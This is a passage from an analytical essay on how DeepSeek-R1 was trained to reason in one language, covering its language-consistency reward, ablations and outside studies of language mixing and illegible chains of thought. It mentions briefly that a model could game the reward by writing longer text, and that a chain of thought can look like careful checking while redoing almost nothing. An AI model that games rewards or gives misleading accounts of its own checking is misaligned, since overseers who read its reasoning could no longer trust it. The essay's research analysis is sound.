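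The cold-start data put the reasoning into one language, but it also changed the tone, added a written solution and included very easy problems. DeepSeek reports no experiment to measure any performance lost through rewriting, such as fine-tuning one copy of V3-Base on R1-Zero's unedited correct answers and another on rewritten versions of the same answers. It did test the language-consistency reward separately, but on a much smaller model.

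The gains are also hard to credit to readability. None of the tests in the table measures whether a person can follow the chain of thought. For AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, DeepSeek gave the judging model only the text after the chain of thought. The helpfulness reward was also based only on that text, so R1 could improve a great deal on these tests without any change in its chain of thought. DeepSeek had also built the training data for the helpfulness reward by asking V3 to compare pairs of answers in Arena-Hard's format, so the final jump on Arena-Hard, from 75.6 to 92.3, partly reflects training on a task very close to the test. Evidence on how readable R1's reasoning was has to come from other measurements, mostly by outsiders.

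### The human tone and its risks

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that first-person reasoning may lead users to trust the model more than they should. They write that this vivid style mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and does not show that the model has acquired human-like intelligence.

The warning is useful because the style came from two sources. R1-Zero had developed the rechecking on its own, but annotators and a rewriting model gave R1 much of its casual, confiding voice. A "hmm" in R1's reasoning may therefore be weak evidence that the model is likely to be wrong.

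The mathematics example from the training data shows how this could mislead someone. After deriving the formula for *S*ₙ, the model writes "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". It then lists the steps it has already taken, starting with the statement that the first was done correctly, and concludes "Yeah, that seems to check out." This recalculates almost nothing, though it reads like a careful review. The model does a real check only near the end, when it puts *n* = 12 into the formula and gets √21,025 = 145. Because the answer is right, the example passed DeepSeek's filter, and R1 learned from both kinds of checking.

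Guo and colleagues also concede that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors". This is in tension with the January claim that human priors had improved performance. R1-Zero's lead on CNMO and GPQA is consistent with the concession, but a simpler possible explanation is that it trained for longer and on longer answers. The filters make the question hard to settle from R1 itself. If R1-Zero or Dev2 found a better method but wrote it in two languages, DeepSeek discarded that solution along with the bad ones.

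## The second correction: a reward for staying in one language

Dev1 learned from the rewritten examples to reason in one language, but in reinforcement learning a correct answer still received the full reward even when the reasoning mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward to the scoring rule.

### The formula and where DeepSeek applied it

*DeepSeek-R1* defines the reward as a fraction:

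*r*(language) = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If 1,900 of the 2,000 words in the chain of thought for a Chinese question are Chinese, the reward is 0.95. The reward ranges from 0 for reasoning entirely in English to 1 for reasoning entirely in Chinese. The formula covers only the chain of thought, so the language of the final answer doesn't affect the reward.

DeepSeek added this fraction directly to the rest of the reward, without scaling it down. It did so in both rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning problems and for other tasks. In the last round, which turned Dev3 into R1, the total was

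*r* = *r*(reasoning) + *r*(general) + *r*(language)

The reasoning term is the rule-based score that R1-Zero received for correctness and format. The general term combines a format score with the scores from the helpfulness and safety models. The safety model scored the whole response, including the chain of thought, but DeepSeek used that model only in the last 400 steps. Until then, the tags and the language were the only features of the chain of thought that affected the reward.

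DeepSeek does not explain how it counted words. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program has to split them, and it is unclear whether formulas and variable names count as English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), the revised version of *Cross-lingual Collapse*, describes one workable method. A program removes the formulas, splits up the remaining text and assigns each piece to a language by its script, for example Cyrillic to Ukrainian and Latin to English. This method can't distinguish languages that share a script, such as Spanish and English, but it would have been enough for DeepSeek's training questions, which were all in Chinese or English.

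In the last round, DeepSeek lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 because higher settings produced incoherent text. This change, as well as the reward, could have reduced language mixing, because a lower temperature makes an unlikely switch of language rarer.

### How the reward changes an update

GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so the effect of the language reward depends on what else differs within the group. The two example groups below are invented. Each has four answers instead of DeepSeek's 16, and every answer has the correct format, so the format reward doesn't affect the comparison.

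| Group | Accuracy | Language | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | +1.34 |
| A | 1 | 0.98 | 1.98 | +0.45 |
| A | 1 | 0.96 | 1.96 | −0.45 |
| A | 1 | 0.94 | 1.94 | −1.34 |
| B | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | +1.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.90 | 1.90 | +1.00 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

All the answers in group A are correct, so without the language reward they would tie and the model would learn nothing from the question. With it, the mean reward is 1.97 and the standard deviation is about 0.022, so language alone determines the update. Even smaller differences would have the same effect. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, shares of 1.000, 0.998, 0.996 and 0.994 would give the same advantages. Language also determines the update when every answer is wrong, and the model then learns to write wrong answers in a single language.

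In group B, the correct answers contain more foreign words than the wrong ones but still earn a higher total reward. The mean reward is 1.45 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The advantages would be the same without the language reward. Training therefore raises the probability of the correct answers' tokens, including those in the wrong language.

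Most real groups probably fall between these extremes. Suppose two answers are correct, with language shares of 1.00 and 0.80, and two are wrong, with the same two shares. Their advantages are about +1.18, +0.78, −0.78 and −1.18, in that order. In this group, whether an answer's probability goes up or down depends on whether it is correct, and its language share affects only the size of the change.

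As the model improves, the language reward determines a growing share of the updates, mostly on questions the model has already mastered. If the model solves a problem half the time, a group of 16 answers is almost never entirely correct. At a success rate of 90%, about 19% of groups are entirely correct, and at 99%, about 85% are.

### Other ways to combine the rewards

The language reward in DeepSeek's formula has the same range as the accuracy reward, from 0 to 1, so a correct answer with its reasoning entirely in the wrong language earns as much as a wrong answer with its reasoning entirely in the right one. Such conflicts between the two rewards should be rare when the questions are in Chinese or English and the model is good at both, but they could matter a great deal with a language that the model handles poorly.

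Later researchers have combined the same ingredients differently. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, give the language reward only when the answer is correct, and make it worth half as much as correctness. *LANG* (2026) uses an all-or-nothing reward. The response earns 1 if the answer is correct, the format is right and both the reasoning and the answer are in the question's language, and 0 otherwise. With the format reward left out, the three designs score four kinds of response as follows:

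| Response | DeepSeek | Dobler and colleagues | *LANG* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoning in the question's language | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Correct, reasoning in another language | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, reasoning in the question's language | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, reasoning in another language | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dobler and colleagues chose their design after preliminary experiments with less common languages, in which training collapsed or the model learned to satisfy the format reward at the expense of the task. A model that can rarely solve a problem in Swahili, for example, can still earn rewards for layout and language. Making those rewards conditional on a correct answer prevents this, but the model then learns nothing about language from questions it always gets wrong.

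The design in *LANG* also removes the tie, but it treats a correct solution in the wrong language as a complete failure. If no answer in a group meets all the conditions, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. This would happen often in languages the model reasons poorly in. The hints that *LANG* gives the model during training could make such failures less common.

### What the reward does not measure

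The language-consistency reward, which DeepSeek says makes the output more readable, measures only the share of words in the target language. An English proof with its words shuffled into random order would still score 1.00, as would a chain of thought that repeated "wait" a thousand times. The reward therefore does nothing about repetition or missing structure, which DeepSeek had to address through its choice of examples.

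The formula also doesn't measure whether the reasoning leads to the answer. A model could work through a problem entirely in Chinese, make a mistake and still give the correct answer, and it would receive the full reward for both accuracy and language. DeepSeek had guarded against this kind of mismatch in the cold-start data through its instructions to V3.

The formula deducts as much for a foreign word that readers understand as for one they don't. One example that Li and colleagues collected from QwQ-32B-Preview is a Chinese sentence about division by zero that uses the English word "undefined". They argue that the word is less ambiguous than its two Chinese equivalents, one of which can also mean "meaningless" and the other "not yet defined". Many Chinese readers with mathematical training would understand the English word at once.

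Another weakness is that the reward measures the share of foreign words, not how often the language changes. A single English paragraph and 40 scattered English words can receive the same score, although the scattered words may be more distracting. This may help explain an odd result in Li and colleagues' MATH-500 test. On Chinese problems, R1 switched languages about 20 times as often as R1-Zero, but less than half as much of its text was in another language. By DeepSeek's training measure, R1 was more consistent than R1-Zero in that test.

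Length also affects the reward. Ten English words reduce it by 0.05 in a 200-word chain of thought, but by only 0.002 in a 5,000-word one. A model could therefore raise its reward by writing more instead of switching languages less, though there is no evidence that R1 did this.

*Think Natively* (2025) also tries to assess the content of the reasoning. It keeps a language-consistency reward and adds another for how closely the reasoning matches the model's reasoning in English. Fluent nonsense in the right language should then score badly. However, using English as the standard could pass on mistakes in the English reasoning and discourage different but equally good methods.

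### DeepSeek's test on a smaller model

To measure the effect of the reward, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller model with and without it, a test known as an ablation. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba on R1's training examples.

The model's language consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 steps of reinforcement learning without the reward, but remained stable with it. The vertical axis of the published graph runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even without the reward, the model seems to have kept at least about 86% of its words in the target language.

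DeepSeek had already trained the model on text filtered to remove language mixing. Guo and colleagues describe this text as R1's cold-start data, but elsewhere in the supplement they say the distilled models learned from the larger collection of 800,000 examples. DeepSeek filtered both collections this way, so the decline is good evidence that clean examples do not prevent mixing for long once a model is trained to give correct answers.

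The reward had little effect on mathematics. Guo and colleagues report comparable AIME results with and without it, and a "slight degradation" on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. They give no figure for the loss, but the axis of their programming graph runs only from 38% to 50%, so the gap is at most about 12 percentage points. It is probably much smaller, since they call it "slight".

DeepSeek does not explain why programming suffered and mathematics did not. The way it counted words may be the cause. Function names and programming keywords are mostly English, even when the reasoning around them is Chinese. If they were counted as English words, the reward would have penalised a normal way of discussing code in Chinese. The difference could also be chance, since the graphs compare a single run of each version.

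It is unclear how well these results apply to R1. The test model had about 1% of R1's parameters, was built on another company's base model and specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek published no comparison between R1 and a version trained without the reward. Such a test would have been affordable, since all of R1's training after the data preparation cost about $82,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price.

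DeepSeek measured the loss in accuracy only in the 7-billion-parameter model, and only in programming, but other researchers have treated it as a finding about R1. Li and colleagues write that discouraging language mixing in R1 reduced its accuracy, and cite this as a reason to think that mixing helps reasoning. Their own experiments are all in mathematics, where DeepSeek found no clear loss. The misreading is easy to make because *DeepSeek-R1* mentions the loss while describing R1's training and leaves the details of the test to an appendix.

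For the same reason, the ablation provides little evidence that the language reward caused R1's low score on CNMO, the Chinese mathematics olympiad. But it does not rule out that explanation, because restricting a model to one language may hurt a small model less than a large one that has learned better ways to use two.

### The cost in languages with less training text

R1's training questions were in the two languages V3-Base handled best. Staying in one language can lower a model's performance much more when the model is weaker in that language.

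*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, a small model from Meta. The researchers translated GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, into Ukrainian and trained the model on it with GRPO. At first the model reasoned mostly in Ukrainian. Between about step 100 and step 250 it switched almost completely to English, and its accuracy rose sharply over the same steps. In one published example, it got a problem wrong in Ukrainian at step 100 and solved it in English at step 200.

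This probably happened because the model's occasional attempts in English succeeded more often than those in Ukrainian, so GRPO kept reinforcing the use of English. This is a clear case of the reward for correct answers favouring one language, unlike the language mixing in R1-Zero.

The researchers tried several ways of keeping the model in Ukrainian. The language-consistency reward prevented the collapse almost entirely, but accuracy rose less than without it. Two other methods had a similar result. One made sampling more conservative during training, either by lowering the temperature or restricting the choice to the most likely tokens that together have 80% of the probability. The other trained the model on four languages at once.

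| Model | Accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K | Words in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Trained for correct answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| With a temperature of 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| With only the likeliest tokens | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| With four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% |

Models trained with each of these methods scored five to eight points lower than with unrestricted training. The models that stayed in Ukrainian still scored about ten points higher than before training. The gap with unrestricted training was larger on a Ukrainian version of the harder MATH-500 problems, at 10 to 14 points.

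The first version of the paper, released in June 2025, reported that the language-consistency reward lowered performance by roughly 5 to 10 points. It also called the loss of a language largely irreversible, because further training hardly restored it. The evidence came from more GRPO training of a model distilled from R1, so it showed only that one kind of training had failed. The revised paper's abstract and conclusion omit this claim. In any case, DeepSeek avoided the problem by not building R1 on R1-Zero's weights.

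How far a model drifted depended on both the language and the model. When trained on GSM8K in Chinese or Japanese, Llama and a small Qwen model kept more than 90% of their words in that language. When trained in Thai, Llama still wrote mostly in Thai, but Qwen stopped using it. OLMo 2, which had learned almost entirely from English text, switched to English in all five languages tested.

The difficulty of the problems also affected the language of the reasoning. After 2,000 steps of training on Korean arithmetic, 94% of the words in the Qwen model's reasoning on such problems were Korean. When the researchers added harder problems to the training, the share fell to 14.5%. Accuracy on Korean MATH-500 problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%, although some of that gain presumably came from practising on harder material. The result is relevant to R1, which DeepSeek trained on difficult problems, because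 a model that keeps to one language on easy problems may not do so on hard ones.

These experiments mainly used models with one to three billion parameters. Dobler and colleagues, at Apple and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany, ran a broader study with nine models of up to eight billion parameters in 11 languages. During training, they rewarded some versions for reasoning in the question's language and others for reasoning in English. Both rewards worked well. In languages from the training data, models rewarded for using the question's language did so in 94.9% of responses.

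English gave slightly better results, with an average advantage of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Japanese or Chinese. Dobler and colleagues point out that earlier studies, which had found losses of ten points or more, had trained the models in the language only briefly or not at all. Some of the apparent disadvantage of reasoning in another language may therefore come from too little training in it.

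Dobler and colleagues compared two language rewards, whereas DeepSeek compared a language reward with none. Dobler's team also left out any pairing of model and language where the model used the language in less than 2.5% of its initial responses, since a reward cannot reinforce something the model almost never does. The small average gap therefore excludes some of the languages that would probably have been most difficult.

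The averages also include some serious failures. When Dobler and colleagues trained Google's gemma-3-1b on Swahili questions and rewarded reasoning in Swahili, it became much worse at easy mathematics than before training, but it improved when they rewarded English instead. SmolLM3-3B, from Hugging Face, also lost much of its ability on hard mathematics problems after training to reason in Chinese, and the English reward largely prevented the loss. Dobler and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so individual cases like these are less certain than the overall pattern.

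Their results also cover languages that are missing from the training data. When models trained on one language, and rewarded for using it, were given questions in a new language, they reasoned in the training language in 51% of cases and in the question's language in only 35%. After training on all 11 languages, they consistently used the question's language, even for Italian, Korean and Portuguese, which were not among the 11. The models seem to learn the general rule "use the language of the question" only from a varied set of languages, so the two in R1's reinforcement learning data, Chinese and English, may not be enough.

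### Whether mixing languages helps reasoning

If mixing languages helps a model to reason, the language-consistency reward removes something useful. Li and colleagues make the most direct case for this view. Their main evidence is the 5.6-point drop in QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy when they blocked English (*p* = 0.0017). However, blocking English had the opposite effect on China's college entrance examination, which suggests that the model did not always switch at the right times.

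Li and colleagues then tested whether better-timed language switches would help. At thousands of points in the model's responses, they either prevented a switch or forced one, and recorded whether the final answer changed between right and wrong. They used the results to train a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from the main model's internal activity whether a switch would help. When the probe controlled the switching, accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH-500 and 2.92 points on the examination questions.

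The probe improved results on the examination questions even though Chinese was the stronger language there and two thirds of its interventions encouraged English. This suggests that a well-placed English term can help even when reasoning entirely in English would not. The improvements were small and varied considerably with the choice of training and test questions (standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12 points). On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the largest gain was 3.33 points, or one more correct answer.

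Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found indirect support for the same view in *Beyond English-Centric Training*. They used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on mathematics problems in several languages, then tested it in ten. Average accuracy was 71.5% after training on German problems and 62.7% after training on English ones. They suggest that one possible reason for the difference is that the model reasoned in a language other than the question's, but they call this analysis preliminary. According to Dobler and colleagues, Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall by up to 10 points when they rewarded reasoning in Chinese or German. The reward may not have caused the whole drop, because they combined it with prompts that forced the model to use the language.

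An earlier study by Xie and colleagues concluded that mixing languages harms reasoning. Li and colleagues discount it because it used a smaller model and a single set of logic puzzles. Their own evidence is similarly limited, since they ran their interventions on one model and only in mathematics.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two effects as one. A model may do better because it switches to a language in which it reasons well, or because it combines the strengths of two languages. The Ukrainian experiment shows only the first effect, since Llama stopped using Ukrainian rather than combining it with English. The larger gaps that Dobler and colleagues found for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili fit the same explanation. The only strong evidence that combining languages helps comes from the work with the probe, and the benefit there is small.

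How a model is kept to one language also matters. Li and colleagues blocked English while the model was answering, after the model had learned to rely on English. The language-consistency reward acts during training, so the model has thousands of steps to find good solutions in a single language. This may be why DeepSeek saw no clear loss in mathematics while Li and colleagues measured a drop of 5.6 points.

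The reward also allows some useful mixing. In its Chinese answers, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote about 4.3% of its text in another language. Under DeepSeek's formula, this would lower the reward by about 0.043 points per answer. If the freedom to mix raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, it would add 0.056 points on average, slightly more than the penalty. This comparison is rough because GRPO compares responses within a group, and when all of them are correct, even slight mixing counts against a response. But it suggests that a reward of this kind should remove long passages in the wrong language more reliably than an occasional helpful term.

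The reward probably reduced R1's accuracy only slightly on questions in Chinese and English. V3-Base's training data included large amounts of text in both languages, so R1 had less to gain from switching between them than Llama had from switching out of Ukrainian. The reward would be harder to justify in a language that the model handles poorly, where readers might have to accept more wrong answers to get reasoning they can follow. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* proposes a compromise, in which the model reasons in whatever way works best and then explains its answer in the user's language. R1 already writes such an explanation after its chain of thought. A reader who wants to check how the model reached its answer still needs the chain of thought to be in one language, because the explanation can leave out mistakes, but a reader who wants only a correct solution may not.

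## How readable and consistent the finished R1 was

DeepSeek's benchmark results don't show how well the two corrections worked on R1's chain of thought. Most of the evidence on that comes from outsiders, who usually tested R1 without also testing R1-Zero.

### The limitation DeepSeek acknowledged

*DeepSeek-R1* lists language mixing among the finished model's limitations. DeepSeek optimised R1 for Chinese and English, and warns that it may reason and reply in English when the question is in another language. The company suggests this may happen because R1 gets better results in the two languages that dominate its base model. It hoped to fix the problem in a later update.

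Reasoning entirely in English is a slightly different fault from the one DeepSeek described in R1-Zero, which mixed two languages in one chain of thought. The English may be clear, but a user who knows only Spanish cannot check it.

### How much R1 mixes languages

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve reasoning models, including R1, six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from it, and models from Alibaba and Google.

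The main test used logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Zoey says Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave, so Zoey must be a knave and Oliver a knight. The number of characters ranges from two to eight, which makes the difficulty easy to control. GPT-4o mini translated the puzzles from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi and Japanese. A second test used multiple-choice questions from 18 subjects in 15 languages, but its published results cover the distilled models and R1's competitors, not R1 itself.

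To measure mixing, Wang and colleagues split each chain of thought at the line breaks and had a program identify the language of each line. They averaged the shares over all the responses and calculated the entropy of the result:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of language *i*. Entropy is zero when only one language appears and rises as the shares become more even. It has a serious weakness as a measure of language mixing, which four invented sets of responses to French questions illustrate (with natural logarithms):

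| Chains of thought | Shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All entirely in French | 100% French | 0 |
| All entirely in English | 100% English | 0 |
| Half entirely in French, half entirely in English | 50% each | 0.69 |
| All switch from French to English halfway | 50% each | 0.69 |

A low score therefore shows that one language dominated, though not necessarily the user's. A high score could come from the model switching languages within a chain of thought or between responses.

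These are the scores on the logic puzzles for R1, for the largest distilled model, and for the Llama model from Meta on which DeepSeek built it:

| Language of the puzzle | R1 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| English | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| French | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Japanese | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
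| Average | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

R1 kept almost entirely to one language on Chinese and English puzzles, which fits DeepSeek's account. It mixed languages most on French puzzles, with a score of 0.48. Wang and colleagues do not give the base of the logarithm used in the score. If only two languages appeared, 0.48 means that about 18% of the lines were in the less common one with natural logarithms, or about 10% with base 2.

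They conclude that R1 still mixes languages despite the language-consistency reward, and that training this out of the model remains difficult. The first conclusion is sound, but R1's scores only weakly support the second. DeepSeek applied the reward to questions in Chinese and English, and R1 now mixes languages very little when answering them. The French and Hindi scores show that staying in one language did not carry over reliably to languages missing from that training, but they don't show that the reward would fail if DeepSeek used it in French.

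Across the models, final answers were usually in the user's language even when the reasoning was not. Wang and colleagues think this is because developers reward the answer and leave the reasoning unconstrained. That explanation doesn't fit R1 well, since DeepSeek's language reward covered only the chain of thought. The fine-tuning examples are a more likely reason, because DeepSeek had V3 write the solutions in the question's language.

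### Harder problems

Language mixing mostly increased with the number of characters in the logic puzzle. In the multiple-choice test, R1-Distill-Llama-70B had an entropy of 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Entropy was also higher in scientific and technical subjects than in the humanities. Some of this may come from the measurement, because harder mathematics has more lines made up mostly of symbols, which give the program little text for identifying the language. The logic puzzles are better evidence that difficulty affects language mixing, because they contain hardly any formulas.

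Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found a much sharper effect in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the small model on which DeepSeek had tested its language reward. They gave it mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty in eight languages, and told it each time to reason and answer in the language of the problem. In three of the languages, it obeyed on the easiest level and almost completely stopped obeying on the next:

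| Language | Reasoning in the requested language, easiest level | Next level | Accuracy, easiest level | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

The model did better on the harder problems, presumably because it had switched to a language it reasons in better. Arabic and French had similarly steep drops. Russian declined only gradually, from 97.1% on the easiest level to 86.7% on the hardest, and English and Chinese stayed high.

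The problems came from the *PolyMath* benchmark (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its easiest level consists of school word problems, in which about 97% of the text is ordinary language. At the next level, about 44% is ordinary language and the rest is formulas. So the collapse may be partly due to the different kind of text and not only to the greater difficulty.

These figures come from the distilled model, which DeepSeek fine-tuned without reinforcement learning and therefore without the language reward, so they don't measure R1 itself. *PolyMath* tested R1 and seven other reasoning models in 18 languages. As a group, these models kept to the question's language less well than non-reasoning models did, especially in the chain of thought. Their accuracy tended to rise when the researchers told them to think in English, and usually fell when they were told to use the question's language.

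### Forcing the model to use one script

Wang, Lange and colleagues tested the effect of language on accuracy more directly. While a model was writing its chain of thought, they blocked every token outside a chosen script, such as the Latin alphabet or Chinese characters. The model could then answer in any script. They restricted scripts rather than languages because English and French share many tokens, whereas Hindi and English share none.

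They ran this experiment on three distilled models with 14, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The average accuracy on the logic puzzles was as follows:

| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Its own script | Latin script | Chinese characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% |
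| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% |

Reasoning in the Latin script raised accuracy by 14 to 24 percentage points on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Hindi puzzles rose from 33% to 71%. When the models had to reason in the Hindi script, they failed almost every puzzle.

These results mostly concern which language a model reasons in, rather than whether combining several helps. Wang and colleagues report that allowing two scripts worked no better than allowing the best single one. Their data generally support this, with a striking exception. On Arabic puzzles, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 35% with no script restriction, 49% when limited to Latin script, and 81% when limited to Arabic and Chinese characters. They don't explain this result.

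R1 would probably benefit much less, because it already solved between 88% and 100% of the Hindi puzzles at each difficulty level without any restriction. R1's published scores for five, six and eight characters are identical in all six languages, so some of them are probably copying errors. Making R1 reason in Hindi might reduce its accuracy much less than it did for the distilled models, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

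### A possible internal cause

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and only the last one produces the next token. The logit lens translates the activity in an earlier layer into the token the model would produce if it stopped there. Wang and colleagues used it to see which script predominated at each layer of the distilled models.

On Hindi puzzles, Latin script predominated in most layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, and Hindi script appeared only near the final layer. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose both inside the model and in its written reasoning. The two shares had correlations of 0.72 to 0.996 for the scripts and models tested. Wang and colleagues conclude that language mixing reflects the model's internal preferences. On this account, a model asked in Hindi works largely in representations close to English and converts them to Hindi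 in the late layers, and the conversion fails more often on harder problems.

The idea is plausible, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on only seven difficulty levels, and any two quantities that rise steadily with difficulty will correlate strongly, even if neither causes the other. Wang and colleagues also did not trace the preference to a stage of training, so their work neither confirms nor refutes DeepSeek's explanation that the base model is responsible.

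### Reports of gibberish

A chain of thought can stay in one language and still make no sense. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Arun Jose, 2025) reported this fault in R1. According to *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a later reanalysis by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, Jose gave R1 the first 100 science questions of GPQA Diamond, without the answer choices to make the questions harder. Jose collected three responses to each question and had GPT-4o grade the chains of thought, with higher scores for less legible text. R1's average was 4.30, and 29.4% of the responses scored above 7. One of those responses included the words "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products, thus answer a 2".

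Nostalgebraist suspected that Jose's results came from a faulty set-up, not from a serious readability problem that DeepSeek had left in R1. Nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal and had usually found its reasoning fluent, even on hard questions. R1's weights are public, so many companies run it on their own servers, and Jose's results came from one of these companies, Targon. When R1 is set up incorrectly, it can lapse into strings of unrelated words, in its answers as well as its reasoning.

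To check, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita:

| Host | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.31 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (nostalgebraist) | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5, and only three scored exactly 5. The grader criticized those three for problems such as repetitive explanations and confusing chemical notation. Both hosts apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision does not explain the difference. R1 solved fewer problems on Targon than on Novita, as would be expected of a badly configured model, which suggests that Targon's set-up was at fault.

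This convinced Jose that bad hosting had contaminated the results. Jose added that the grader had given poor scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and the limits of using a language model as the judge.

The gibberish was more common on hard questions. On questions where Targon's responses had an average score of 7 or more, Novita's were wrong 48% of the time, compared with 28.8% overall. Hard questions usually need longer chains of thought, which give a faulty set-up more chances to cause errors.

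Jose and nostalgebraist also discussed whether the illegible passages helped R1 reach its answers. On the same difficult questions, Targon's responses were wrong 78% of the time, so the gibberish was clearly worse than R1's legible reasoning. Jose pointed out that it might still be better than no reasoning at that point. In another experiment, Jose had collected 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions clearer reasoning was right noticeably more or less often. To settle the question, someone would have to cut out the illegible passages and see whether the answers changed, which nostalgebraist did not try.

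R1's reasoning on hard science questions was therefore mostly legible when the model ran properly, though there is no perfect standard for "properly" because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service. For users, the host can affect legibility as much as the training does. Shafique and Marchisio found that compression can also affect which language a model reasons in. When they compressed the 7-billion-parameter distilled model to 4-bit weights, a common way to save memory, the share of its reasoning in the requested language fell by an average of 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the compression method.

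### How people rated R1's reasoning

A grader that looks for gibberish will miss text that is grammatical but exhausting to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) instead asked people how readable the reasoning traces were.

The questions were about which events happened at the same time, and each came with a list of facts. One group of 25 people read five of R1's chains of thought, together with the questions and answers. Other groups of the same size read short summaries of R1's reasoning, explanations that GPT-4o mini had written afterwards, or brief traces that a program had assembled from the relevant facts. Everyone gave ratings from 1 to 5:

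| Statement or question | R1's reasoning | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| How mentally demanding was the task? | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

R1's reasoning scored slightly above the midpoint of the scale for clarity but was very tiring to read. Comparing it with GPT-4o mini's summaries puts R1 at a disadvantage, because GPT-4o mini was told to keep each summary under 100 words, and a chain of thought with detours and reversals will always take more work to read than a summary of it. The study covers only one kind of question, and only cases where R1 answered correctly.

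Bhambri and colleagues also fine-tuned four small models on each kind of text. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on R1's chains of thought, although people liked those least. The researchers conclude that developers should use the reasoning to improve the model and write separate explanations for users.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that other models, as well as people, increasingly read chains of thought, either to monitor the model that wrote them or to learn from it. Bhambri and colleagues' training results suggest that text people find tiring to read may still suit a small model very well.

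### What has been measured against R1-Zero

None of these studies shows that R1 is more readable than R1-Zero. Wang, Lange and colleagues left R1-Zero out because they lacked the computing resources, and Bhambri and colleagues compared R1 only with rewritten or simplified text. Jose tested both models, but nostalgebraist doubted both results for the same reason, and the new run covered only R1.

Few direct comparisons of R1 and R1-Zero exist, and their results are mixed. In Li and colleagues' test on Chinese mathematics problems, R1 wrote a smaller share of its text in another language than R1-Zero did, but switched languages more often. ARC Prize noticed hardly any incoherence even in R1-Zero, although R1's responses were about 45% shorter.

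DeepSeek measured a large improvement in the text after the chain of thought, where R1-Zero had given only a bare result. The judging models' preference for R1's answers is good evidence of this, and anyone can see the difference by comparing the two models' answers. DeepSeek also says that the chain of thought itself became easier to follow, but it published no readability score for either model. The claim is believable because DeepSeek filtered and rewrote the training examples for that purpose.

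### Readable reasoning may not be faithful

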